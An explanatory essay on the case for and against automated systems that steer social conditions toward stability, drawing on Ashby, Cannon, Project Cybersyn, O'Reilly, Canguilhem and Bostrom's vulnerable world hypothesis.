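# Homeostatic AI Systems That Optimise Social Conditions Toward Stability: The Case For and Against

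## What it means for an AI system to hold a society steady

A steering system is an automated system that measures social conditions and acts on people's incentives, information or rules to keep those conditions near a target. It is usually compared to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating to reach the temperature somebody has set. The idea of applying this principle to a society goes back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener, W. Ross Ashby and others developed in the mid-twentieth century. The technical means to gather information about individuals and give them incentives on a vast scale are new, according to *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019).

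Nobody has built such a system for a whole society, so the dispute over whether anybody should is about a hypothetical design, and is hard to follow without some idea of how that design would work.

### The parts of the loop

In an invented city of a million people, a steering system collects weekly data on asking rents, the share of the workforce in jobs, and the number of emergency calls about street disorder. The city council has chosen the targets: 95 percent of the workforce in jobs, rents rising no faster than wages, and fewer than 400 calls a week. When a large factory closes, the share in jobs drops to 92.5 percent and calls rise to 600 a week. The system raises the subsidy for firms that hire, sends extra patrols to the two districts nearest the factory, and moves job notices up and furious posts down in the city app's news feed. A week later, it takes new measurements and adjusts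 its response.

Parts of this resemble existing proposals. Appel (2026), in *How New York City Can Use Artificial Intelligence*, urges New York to build models that predict where nightlife disorder, overflowing rubbish or subway crowding is likely, using data it already collects, so that it can send services early. The subsidies and news feeds in the invented city are not part of Appel's proposal.

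Control engineers would recognise every part of the loop. The programs that count rents, jobs and calls are the sensors. The council's targets are the set-points, a set-point being the value or range that a regulator tries to maintain. Comparing the measurement with the set-point gives the error, here 2.5 points of employment. The subsidy, the patrols and the feed are the actions, and the people of the city are the controlled system, or "plant". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the rule in its simplest form as

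u = K(r − y)

where u is the correction, r the set-point, y the measurement and K the gain, which fixes how strongly the system reacts to a given error. If K is 40 million euros of subsidy per percentage point, an error of 2.5 points calls for 100 million euros.

This is negative feedback, in which the correction pushes the quantity back toward its set-point. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as would happen if the city cut services wherever calls went up and the cuts produced more calls. A subsidy that the council fixes for ten years regardless of employment involves no feedback.

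Regulating a city differs from heating a room in two ways. A radiator warms the air directly, whereas a subsidy works only if people notice it and change what they do. Cristianini and Scantamburlo treat incentives as the actuators of a social loop, and they point out that this assumes citizens adapt rationally to whatever earns them a benefit. The sensors are also less direct. Emergency calls are a proxy for unrest, meaning a measurable substitute for it, and people can change a proxy without changing what it represents. University rankings began as a way to hold universities to account, but universities then hired "ranking managers" and altered internal rules to raise their scores.

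In 2013, the American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly made a much-discussed proposal for governing in this way, in the chapter *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation* in *Beyond Transparency*. He called for a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is happening, algorithms that adjust to new data, and periodic checks of whether the algorithms themselves are right. His best existing example is the central bank, which adjusts the money supply to manage inflation and interest rates and is judged on figures that everyone can see. The example is only partial, because a committee of people decides on the adjustment. O'Reilly also imagined road tolls that change with actual traffic, and he named some risks, including that officials would use data collected for one purpose for another. He has since said, in Futurism's *Tim O'Reilly talks algorithmic regulation*,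 that he regrets the name "algorithmic regulation" because it makes an easy target.

### Homeostasis, and who picks the variables

A body runs many such loops at once. In an overheated person the skin flushes and sweats, and in a cold one the muscles shiver and give off heat. Homeostasis is this active holding of a quantity within limits despite disturbances. The physiologist Walter Cannon described it as a "dynamic equilibrium", as Sarosiek (2024), in *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence*, recounts, and the adjective is important. The limits usually form a band, and the quantity can wander a good deal inside it. (Wang and colleagues and Sarosiek apply the idea inside an AI agent, to its own goals or internal state, which is a separate matter from holding a society steady.)

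Ashby, a British psychiatrist, called the quantities that must stay within limits the essential variables. A man is unharmed if his hair goes from four inches to one, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure goes from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. An experimenter can find an animal's essential variables by displacing each quantity and seeing whether the animal recovers or changes into something very different, for example by dying.

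The analogy with a society is strained here because a society can change its government, its religion and most of its industries and still survive, so it has no clear equivalent of death to determine which variables matter. Somebody has to choose them. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) openly left that choice out of his theory. He assumed throughout that outside considerations had already settled the goal, and asked only how to reach it.

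In *The rise of data and the death of politics*, the critic Evgeny Morozov (2014) builds much of his reply to O'Reilly on this gap. He argues that talk of a "desired outcome" hides the question of who desires it. He cites the Italian *redditometro*, a tool that compares what people spend with the income they declare. It may well catch ordinary tax evaders, but it is useless against very rich families who move money offshore or get exemptions written into the law, so whether it works depends on what one wanted from it. A feedback loop may therefore succeed in holding its variable steady and still leave largely open whose desired outcome it serves.

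Ashby's own mathematics makes the choice of target even more important. A perfect regulator can produce any chosen outcome whatever the disturbance, so whoever sets its target has complete control over the outcome. In the invented city, the better the system works, the more power the people who set its target at 95 percent have.

### Changing the rules when they fail

A thermostat wired backwards will keep heating a room that is already too hot. Ashby wanted a machine that could correct this kind of fault without help, so he built the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and each unit sent a current to the other three. Switches with 25 positions each, set to values from a table of random numbers, controlled the strength and direction of these links, giving 390,625 possible arrangements. The switches did not move while the magnets stayed near the centre. When a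 magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, its switch moved to the next position and kept moving until the magnet came back. In one demonstration with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection by hand and the magnet swung away from the centre. The switch moved through three settings that failed to stabilise the magnet before reaching a fourth that did.

Ashby called this property ultrastability. In lecture notes, Di Paolo (2006) describes it as double feedback. One loop runs between the organism and its surroundings, and a second changes the organism's own parameters whenever its essential variables go out of bounds. In the city, the first loop would adjust the subsidy every week. If employment stayed below its band for two years with the subsidy at its maximum, the second loop would scrap the subsidy rule and try something else, such as paying for retraining. O'Reilly's periodic check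 of the algorithms plays the same role in his scheme, which is why Morozov traces the scheme back to Ashby.

Ultrastability can be read in two ways, and the difference would matter a great deal in politics. Ashby's homeostat keeps its limits fixed and changes how it stays within them. In Wang and colleagues' restatement for AI agents, the slow outer loop revises the limits themselves when the system keeps leaving them. If employment in a city fell below a target of 95 percent, a system of Ashby's kind would look for another way to reach the target, while one built on the newer reading might lower it to 90 percent, and both would report a return to stability.

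The homeostat was also a small physical device with nothing at stake, and it searched blindly. It tried one arrangement after another and stopped at the first that kept the magnets within limits, whether or not a better one existed. In a city, residents would have to live through each failed setting. A system left alone may also never settle down. The online essay *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* rightly says that Ashby overstated his case when he wrote that all isolated determinate systems move toward equilibrium, since some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states and never come to rest.

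### How many responses a regulator needs

Ashby's best-known result sets a limit on what any regulator can do. He uses a table to describe a game between a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column as its response, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so the regulator needs a different response to each disturbance to reach the same outcome.

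Suppose the city faces ten kinds of trouble, from a factory closure to a heatwave to a bank failure, and has four responses. Any given outcome, including the one the council wants, can appear at most once in each of the four columns. So at most four of the ten troubles can end in the wanted outcome. The remaining six must end some other way, and since a second outcome can also cover at most four of them, a third is unavoidable. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c different outcomes, here 10/4 = 2.5, which means three. With variety measured in logarithms this becomes

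V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

or, in the example, about 3.3 bits less 2 bits, leaving 1.3. This is the law of requisite variety: a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it must counter.

Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a theorem about tables, so no new invention can overturn it. But a real society may not fit the table, for at least two reasons. First, many disturbances die down by themselves, and Ashby's extended version of the theorem subtracts a further term for what the environment absorbs. The reference entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which gets by in a complicated environment with two actions, moving at random more or less. Second, more than one outcome may be acceptable. If the council would accept any of three outcomes, four responses might cover all ten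 troubles, because each acceptable outcome can take care of up to four. Keeping a society within a wide band therefore takes a much less capable regulator than holding it to an exact target.

Ashby's law also explains why people think AI could regulate a society better than existing institutions can. Ashby applied the law to dictators and concluded that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was no greater than that of one man, though he added that this still had to be tested. A ministry with four policy levers is similarly limited. A system that can set a different incentive for each of a million residents has vastly more possible responses. But a regulator is also limited by the information it receives, so these incentives are of little use if the system's sensors can distinguish only four kinds of trouble.

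### Four things that "stable" can mean

Ashby mentions a thermostat that must usually keep the temperature between 36 and 37 degrees and, if something pushes it 10 degrees off, bring it back within one minute. Staying in range and recovering quickly are different abilities. A large, well-insulated tank of water hardly varies from day to day but takes hours to recover from a load of ice. A small tank with a strong heater drifts more but recovers fast.

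People who call a society stable may mean that it varies little or that it recovers quickly. They may also mean resilience, a term long used in ecology for the size of shock a system can absorb and still keep functioning. Or they may mean that nothing changes, with the same institutions, the same families in the same districts, and the same party in office.

A society can easily have low variation without being resilient. Imagine one city where unemployment stays at 5 percent for twenty years, then a bank failure drives it to 25 percent and it remains there. In a second city, unemployment swings between 3 and 9 percent and comes back down after the same bank failure. The second city is more resilient, but the first has lower variation for those twenty years, and a steering system rated on monthly figures would score very well there.

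Keeping one variable steady can even require large changes in others. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of a searchlight that swings through a wide range of angles as it tracks an aircraft, so that its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. Likewise, keeping 95 percent of a workforce employed while industries come and go may require many people to change trades and move house. Keeping them in the same trades and districts would probably lower the employment rate.

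In much of the argument about steering, each side uses a different one of these meanings. A supporter may promise fewer swings in unemployment while a critic fears that institutions will stop changing, and both could be right.

Holding a variable steady also removes signs of disturbances from its record. Ashby compares temperature records from two water-baths and prefers the one whose record gives no clue to what heat or cold reached it during the day. Airline passengers with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether it is gusty outside. Similarly, if a system held a city's employment perfectly steady, the employment chart would look the same whether or not a factory had closed that year, and anyone relying on the chart would not know about the closure.

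### A machine with people for parts

Cristianini and Scantamburlo offer the most careful description of what a steering system would be as an institution. They start from the social machine, in which people and technical devices together do a task that no single part could easily do. In some social machines, such as an assembly line or a post office, somebody tells the participants what to do. In others, people pursue their own purposes and the task gets done as a by-product. Their example is an online game in which two strangers look at the same picture and score when they type the same word. Its designers found that 5,000 players could label more than 400 million images in a month.

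An autonomous social machine pursues a goal while none of its participants can determine what the whole does. YouTube's recommendation system is an example. Viewers supply its signals by watching, and its recommendations shape what they watch next, but no viewer shares its goal of more engagement or can redirect the system. An assembly line does not qualify, because it cannot react to a change without new instructions from outside. Wikipedia falls in between, since its editors debate and revise the rules they work under. O'Reilly's proposal would qualify if it were applied to all citizens. China's social credit system did not qualify when Cristianini and Scantamburlo wrote, because it relied on blacklists and no algorithm generated the incentives.

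The invented city would also qualify. Residents supply the signals when they sign a lease, take a job or call the police, and they respond to the subsidies and the feed. Under the definition, the participants do not control the system, but Cristianini and Scantamburlo also hold that whoever sets the rules for calculating scores and incentives can steer the group, which agrees with Ashby's point about perfect regulators. Even that power is limited, because the effects can go beyond what the designers intended. For example, banks adopted credit scores to speed up lending decisions, and the scores ended up regulating how consumers behave.

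They also suggest that several separate loops may be safer than one merged score. Merging could make a person's chances of a job depend on their online purchases, an interaction that nobody has studied. This advice is based on theory and on analogies such as stock-market flash crashes, and nobody has tested it on a society.

Most government uses of AI today are not steering systems. *Shanghai launches first human-robot collaborative urban management enforcement pilot program* (Global Times, 2026) describes a pilot in which a drone spots a street-side merchant breaking the rules, human officers assess the case and enforce the law, and a humanoid robot explains the regulations. In *From insight to action* (Airport Technology, 2026), a Huawei executive says that an AI agent in Shenzhen examined 740,000 on-site images around the time of a typhoon and sent more than 2,800 early warnings to front-line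 staff. The same executive describes a fully automatic procedure for dealing with unlicensed street traders. Even that procedure is not a steering system, because it deals with one offence at a time and does not use measurements of the city's condition to change the incentives or rules that residents live under.

The vocabulary tends to blur this distinction. Ulbricht (2021) uses "algorithmic regulation" for any sustained, intentional attempt to influence behaviour or manage risk by algorithmic decision-making. That definition would include many single-task systems, so a finding about algorithmic regulation in this broad sense may be weak evidence about a loop that holds social conditions near a target.

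A government could also cross this boundary without deciding to. Cristianini and Scantamburlo think it unlikely that a European state would openly adopt a full system of this kind. They worry more that one could develop gradually, as a national identity scheme or a score for one profession is linked to other databases. Joining would remain officially voluntary, but people who stayed out would face growing disadvantages. They offer this as a warning and support it with small analogies, such as the identification numbers for researchers that many journals now require. Plans to link separate city systems do exist. Việt Nam News' *AI agents could transform how smart cities operate* (2026) reports that speakers at a forum in Hanoi in October 2026 described AI agents that would coordinate tasks across public services, businesses and urban systems. The guiding principle of the initiative behind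 the plan is that AI should not govern people, and it would make agents pass through gateways that check whom they represent and what they may do.

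## The argument that societies lack the regulators a body has

People who want to steer a society often compare it to a body. A body holds its temperature without conscious effort, whereas a drought or a bank failure can leave millions without work or food. On this view, societies have relied on crude stabilisers and should build better ones.

### Cannon and the specialised worker

Walter Cannon, who coined the word "homeostasis", made this case in 1932 in the epilogue to *The Wisdom of the Body* (French edition: Cannon, 2024, *La sagesse du corps*). His argument starts from the division of labour. A cell living alone finds its own food and gets rid of its own waste. A liver cell can do neither, because it is fixed in place far from any source of food, and it would soon die without the blood and lymph that supply it. Cannon called these fluids the fluid matrix. As long as the body keeps them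 constant, each cell can spend all its time on its own job.

Workers in an industrial city depend on others in much the same way. A skilled mechanic cannot also grow vegetables, sew clothes and fetch fuel. Cannon thought the nearest thing a nation has to blood is its roads, railways, canals and shops, together with the money and credit that let people trade. People can take goods out of this stream only if they put in something of equal value, which for most means labour. So when a new machine replaces thousands of workers, they lose their access to the stream. If people then hoard money out of fear, goods pile up, factories close, and still more workers lose their pay. Cannon stressed that these workers did not cause their misfortune and are too specialised to adapt quickly.

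Cannon observed that the body puts stability ahead of saving resources. It discards sugar when the blood holds too much and burns energy in violent shivering when its temperature falls. It also has a great deal of spare capacity in the heart and lungs. Cannon wanted society to set up an authority with comparable powers. It could limit production to match demand, store goods for emergencies, make workers save part of their wages, and find new jobs and training for the unemployed. It would also watch the flow of trade for early signs of trouble, and Cannon thought that discovering reliable signs would rank among the most important contributions to social science.

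Cannon's account of the brain makes him a forerunner of automated steering, although the plans he discussed involved economic councils and employment offices. Lower centres of the brain run the body's stabilisers automatically, which leaves the cerebral cortex free for other things, and Cannon expected social stabilisers to free people in the same way. He answered the possible objection that such wide control of the economy threatened liberty by citing Robert Henley, an eighteenth-century English Lord Chancellor, who said that people in need are not truly free. He also did not expect a stable society to be dull, since only the basic necessities would be steady, and inventions, quarrels and love affairs would go on as before.

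Most of this argument does not depend on the comparison with the body. The mechanic's dependence on distant strangers is a fact about industrial economies, and in 1932 anyone could see what happened when the flow of trade stopped. Cannon uses the comparison to support a further hope, that good social stabilisers exist and that people can find them, and this part of his case is weaker. The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote to him in April 1939 that his profession had largely discredited analogies between organisms and societies because they added nothing to the understanding of social structure. Cannon defended his approach in "The Body Physiologic and the Body Politic", an address that *Science* printed in 1941. He granted that the analogies had a bad reputation but thought they could still be instructive if they compared functions rather than superficial similarities of structure. In 1949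 Merton described the epilogue's comparisons as "fruitless absurdities", although he admired Cannon's method of working out what a system needs and then looking for whatever supplies it.

Cannon's own account of how the body acquired its stabilisers raises a harder problem. He attributed them to an immensely long series of trials, errors and corrections. Evolution could continue despite the errors because other organisms replaced the ones that died, but a nation has no such replacements. Cannon hoped that intelligence, with the body as an example, would shorten society's search for stabilisers. He also thought this search had already begun, since conservative government tends to provoke a radical revolt and then a return to conservatism, which keeps the swings within rough limits. In this respect he compared society to an amphibian, which controls its internal state much less completely than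 a mammal does.

All of this is argument by analogy, and Cannon attached conditions that later planners have tended to drop. He warned against extending the principles to vast and unwieldy administrative regions, and he preferred adaptable arrangements to a fixed system. Some of his suggestions turned out not to need a central authority monitoring the whole economy. Unemployment insurance, for instance, which he mentions among the plans of his day, is now a standard example of an automatic stabiliser.

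### Dubarle's governing machine

Cannon had no device in mind that could regulate a nation as the lower brain regulates the body. In 1948 Dominique Dubarle, who wrote on science for *Le Monde*, thought one might be coming. His article of 28 December reviewed Norbert Wiener's new book *Cybernetics* and asked where the new calculating machines might lead. *Règne machinal* (2021), by Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the article in full as a warning.

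Dubarle reasoned from machines that already existed. American computers could calculate a shell's path in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to arrive, while a skilled human calculator needed at least two days. Gun directors could estimate an aircraft's next position even though the pilot knew he was being shot at. Dubarle took this as proof that a machine can forecast human behaviour if it works with probabilities. He imagined one that would collect figures on production and markets, allow for the average psychology of the public, and calculate the probable results of each measure a government might take. Eventually the machine might cover the whole range of political decisions and make up for what he considered the obvious inadequacy of politicians and their institutions.

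He borrowed the mechanism from John von Neumann's mathematical theory of games. Governing is like a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned the machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of the game and the only one able to co-ordinate all the parts. Any opponent would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan, and the state could impose this choice without using force.

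Dubarle was no enthusiast, and he gave two reasons why the machine was still some way off. One was the sheer volume of information it would have to gather and process quickly. The other was that the players react to results and change the rules as they go, so that forecasts become unstable. He cited the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. As far as he could see, the forecasts would settle down only if most players were too unaware to react, in which case better-informed players could exploit them, or if most players were willing to defer to a few privileged leaders. Either way he feared a world that produced a statistical happiness for the masses and was worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly. (Wiener took the article seriously enough to answer it in his next book on the subject.)

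The article is speculation, not based on any trial, but it distinguishes two difficulties that are easy to confuse. Computers have greatly reduced the first since 1948 but have done much less about the second, because people who learn of a forecast can still change their behaviour in response, however good the computer that made it.

### Project Cybersyn

The best-known attempt to build something like Dubarle's machine began in Chile in 1971. Salvador Allende, elected president the year before, wanted to make the country socialist by constitutional means. Within about a year his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the most important industries, and it was struggling to manage them. It had also raised demand, with factory workers' real wages up 30 percent on average, so it needed more output to control inflation. As Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*, Fernando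 Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post in the state development agency, wrote in July 1971 to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to managing firms. Beer replied that he would give up any of his existing contracts for the chance to work on the project.

Beer modelled organisations on the human nervous system. He believed that every stable organisation, whether biological, mechanical or social, has the same five-level structure. Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, describes how Beer explained this to President Allende on 12 November 1971. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. He insisted that the system be decentralised and anti-bureaucratic and that workers take part in it. Beer had reserved the top level for the president, but Allende said that it was "el pueblo", the people.

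Beer could get time on only one mainframe computer, so he proposed connecting the factories to it by telex, a network of teleprinters that sent typed messages over long distances. The state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed. This mattered because an unofficial American blockade had left Chile short of foreign currency for imports.

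Factories were to send in production figures every day. Researchers first had to study each nationalised firm, choose which indicators to track and set an acceptable range for each. Suppose a cement works normally makes between 900 and 1,100 tonnes a day and one morning reports 850. A kiln may have broken down for a few hours, or output may be starting a long decline. The software, called Cyberstride, used Bayesian forecasting, a statistical method that revises its estimates with each new figure. It classified a low figure like this one as a temporary dip, the start of a linear or exponential trend, or a sudden step to a new level.

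An alert went first to the people closest to the problem. If they did not resolve it within a limited time, the alert went up a level. In the example, staff at the works would have a chance to repair the kiln before anyone in Santiago heard about it.

This was a clever response to the law of requisite variety. No ministry can prepare a remedy for every broken kiln in a country, but it does not need to if factories handle most breakdowns themselves. Beer expected the government to give up its long monthly and yearly reports and focus where it was most needed. The arrangement also avoids part of the objection, first associated with Friedrich Hayek, that a central planner can never collect what people on the spot know.

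Two further components were meant to help with decisions. An economic simulator would let officials test long-term policies before adopting them, and an operations room would bring all the information together. Beer saw the room as a single control machine made up of people and equipment, and he helped design an interface that required no typing skills. The project's first results came in mid-March 1972 from a temporary program that the consulting firm Arthur Andersen had written in London. The permanent Chilean version was far behind because it had to wait for the studies of the individual firms. Allende visited a prototype of the operations room at the end of that year.

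By then the government had already used the telex network to respond to a national strike, which truck owners began in October 1972 to halt the economy and prepare the ground for a coup. The government extended the network beyond industry, from Arica in the far north to Punta Arenas in the far south, more than 5,000 kilometres apart. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used it to find out which roads were open, track the government's trucks, and direct fuel and raw materials to where they were shortest. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive.

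The episode partly supports the planners. During a real crisis, quick reports from the whole country helped a government absorb a severe shock. But that help came from the telex machines and the people who read the messages and decided what to do. The strike did not test the forecasting software or the system of timed alerts, and nobody can say how the government would have managed with telephones instead.

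Flores and Beer, who had started the project, drew opposite lessons from the strike. Flores still found Cybersyn useful but no longer believed it could regulate problems as large as Chile's, which by then included runaway inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding for the black market and a lack of foreign credit. Beer wanted to extend it from production to distribution and consumption, and to have workers control it and design the models of their own factories. Flores seems to have been right, because a regulator of factory output could not have responded to a foreign credit squeeze even if its software had been completed.

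On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, Allende died, and the project ended. Cybersyn "was never completely implemented", according to a summary of Medina (2011), *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, so it did not show whether software can hold an economy steady. The partial deployment did show the value of fast communication, and it left behind an interesting design.

### O'Reilly's outcomes and rules

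Tim O'Reilly's 2013 proposal for algorithmic regulation comes from Silicon Valley and is not socialist. But Evgeny Morozov, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation*, says it follows the same cybernetic principle as Beer's project: gather as much relevant data as possible and analyse it in real time.

O'Reilly's most useful addition to the planners' case is his distinction, in Beyond Transparency, between what laws should do and what regulations should do. He argues that laws should state goals, rights, outcomes, authorities and limits, in terms broad enough to last. Regulations should be more like code, which programmers revise constantly as they learn what works. He points out that the 1956 act behind the American interstate highways ran to 29 pages and the recent healthcare bill to nearly 2,000. When the details are written into a law, correcting a mistake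 in them requires another law.

He contrasts Google with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The Commission had begun to use algorithms to flag hedge funds whose returns looked too good compared with those of similar funds, but investigators then negotiated each case separately and at length. When Google detects a new kind of spam, it changes its rules, which limits the damage from every spammer who uses that trick. Speed limits are another example. Authorities could use cameras to fine every driver who exceeds a fixed limit, which most people would find alarming. They could also vary the limit with traffic and weather, since slowing cars down is only a means to safe roads.

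Government often does not even take the measurements. O'Reilly asked about a job-search website for veterans that cost $5 million a year and learned that it had a couple of hundred users, or roughly $25,000 per user. No official had the job of routinely calculating that figure. More cautiously than critics usually acknowledge, he recommends that people first collect the data and act on it by hand, and automate an intervention only after it has been shown to work.

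O'Reilly's examples are better evidence for measurement than for steering a society. Google chooses its own target when it fights spam, and he acknowledged that users who dislike the results can go to a competitor. A citizen who dislikes a government's target usually has to wait for an election or move abroad. He also wrote that passengers' ratings had replaced regulation in some car services "seemingly with no ill effect", but gave no figures.

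The four outcomes O'Reilly would write into law are safety, health, fairness and opportunity. Few people oppose any of them, but a system cannot hold "fairness" steady until somebody decides how to measure it, and choosing a measure revives most of the dispute that the broad wording avoided. O'Reilly's division of labour partly answers Morozov's question of who desires the outcome, because a legislature would choose the goals. The legislature could also choose the measures, although legislators would then have to debate statistical definitions they have usually left to officials.

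### From announcement to operation

Recent proposals use AI to help revise the rules, which has always been the slowest part of O'Reilly's scheme. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to track the effects of its laws and suggest amendments. *The Agentic State*, a paper with a broader scope, describes governments in which AI agents do much of the administrative work.

The planners reasonably argue that the technology has changed what is possible. Cybersyn's specialists had to study every firm before the software could monitor it. A language model can read statutes, court rulings and complaints from the public as written, so a government no longer needs to reduce everything to a few daily figures first.

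Even so, the Emirati announcement is evidence only of what a government intends. To show that the plan works, we would need a record of which amendments the system proposed, which of them the government adopted, and what happened to the people affected, preferably compared with laws that officials revised in the ordinary way. As worded, the plan has the system suggest amendments, which leaves the decision to people. It would become a steering system in the full sense only if its suggestions took effect without human judgement, or if officials approved them so routinely that the approval meant little.

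### Canguilhem's objection

In a 1955 lecture, the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem argued that the comparison between a society and a body fails even before technology is considered. The lecture is available in English as *The Problem of Regulation in the Organism and in Society* (Canguilhem, 2012).

Doctors may disagree about what is wrong with a patient and how to treat it, but they agree on the aim, such as getting the liver to secrete bile or the eyes to see. The ideal for a sick organism is a healthy organism of the same species, so the norm comes with the organism's existence. In a society, people of good will can readily agree that child labour, alcoholism and arbitrary policing are evils, but they disagree about the remedies because they disagree about what a good society would be. Canguilhem concluded that a society is more like a tool than an organism, because it has no purpose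 of its own and its regulation is always added by people and always precarious.

He also attacked Cannon's example of the political pendulum. Conservatives and reformers take turns only under parliamentary government, which is a historical invention for channelling discontent, not a property of societies in general. Following the philosopher Henri Bergson, he added that a society remembers, so the swing back is never the same as the swing out. Speaking to the Alliance Israélite Universelle, a Jewish organisation, ten years after the Holocaust, he drew attention to Cannon's claim that corrective forces nearly always stop a nation before it reaches disaster.

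Canguilhem was clearly right about the pendulum, but according to Oberhauser and Arminjon, the editors of the French edition, he misjudged what Cannon wanted. They show that Cannon treated social homeostasis as something to be built, never as a mechanism that already protected everyone. Cannon called for firm state control of the economy and for social insurance, which is hard to reconcile with Canguilhem's picture of him as a purveyor of liberal commonplaces. If societies have no regulators of their own, that is a reason to build some. Cannon could have agreed with Louis-Lazare Kahn, the chairman of the 1955 meeting, who said in the discussion that it was very dangerous to leave societies to themselves on the pretext that they were self-regulating.

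The objection about norms is more serious, since building a regulator does not settle what its targets should be. Probably the best reply starts from Canguilhem's own observation that people agree about evils more easily than about ideals. A regulator could keep a society out of conditions that almost everyone rejects and leave the question of the ideal society open. Cannon comes close to this with his minimum of food, shelter, heating, medical care, and steady work at a wage that will pay for them. Ashby's tables also show that keeping conditions above a minimum demands much less of a regulator than holding them at an exact target.

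This narrows the disagreement a good deal but does not remove it. Two people who both think hunger is an evil may still disagree about how much tax or compulsion is justified to prevent it, and Canguilhem noted that what one person sees as a remedy can look worse than the disease to another. Cannon's scheme raises such disagreements because his authority would have had the power to make workers save and to limit what factories produced. He also thought that the body's lessons applied only to a society protected from large increases in population, whether through births or immigration, because a body makes no provision for newcomers and cells that multiply without restraint form a tumour. His guarantee of food and shelter therefore came with a policy on family size and borders, and no fact about the body settles what a nation's policy on either should be.

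## The argument that stability protects against catastrophe

Cannon wanted social regulators so that people would not go hungry when trade failed. Some recent writers want stability because they fear that a civilisation could destroy itself, or commit itself to a bad future, before it understood what it was doing. A separate argument, from AI safety research, is that an AI that tries to keep things at a target may be less dangerous than one that tries to get as much of something as it can. Neither argument recommends putting a fragile world in the care of an AI with modest goals, although together they can seem to.

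### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

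Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some glass and a piece of metal would have been enough. A government could ban physics research, but some of the banned physicists would work out why, and scientists abroad would discover the same method. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but it would never find them all. Sooner or later some people would blow up cities, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

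Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent almost all serious crime. No institution can reliably make states co-operate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

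Besides lone attackers, governments, ordinary consumption and accidents could also cause a catastrophe. If a new weapon let whichever state struck first escape nearly unharmed, two frightened governments might both rush to strike. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and heating could have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. An accident could result from a miscalculation. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

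### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world government

Bostrom reaches his remedies mostly by elimination. He thinks halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Improving people's motives would do little against lone attackers, since a handful may be enough to cause devastation. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from lone attackers by only 5 or 10 percent. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing to stop individuals, and global governance strong enough to stop states.

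He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far such policing might go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

The number of innocent people the system might jail is more troubling than its price. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He supposes that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. Even this ratio assumes that the system wrongly flags only one person in 10,000 while missing almost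 none of the real plotters. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has shown that any system could be so accurate.

Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball is in sight could be too late, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. International agreement could take even longer. The superpowers spent decades under a nuclear threat that both acknowledged, yet achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused.

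Bostrom asks for the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, and to settle the few international disputes that could devastate civilisation. Nothing in his reasoning supports holding employment at 95 percent or calming a city's news feed. A civilisation could be "stabilised" in his sense and still have large economic and political swings, provided that nobody could devastate it.

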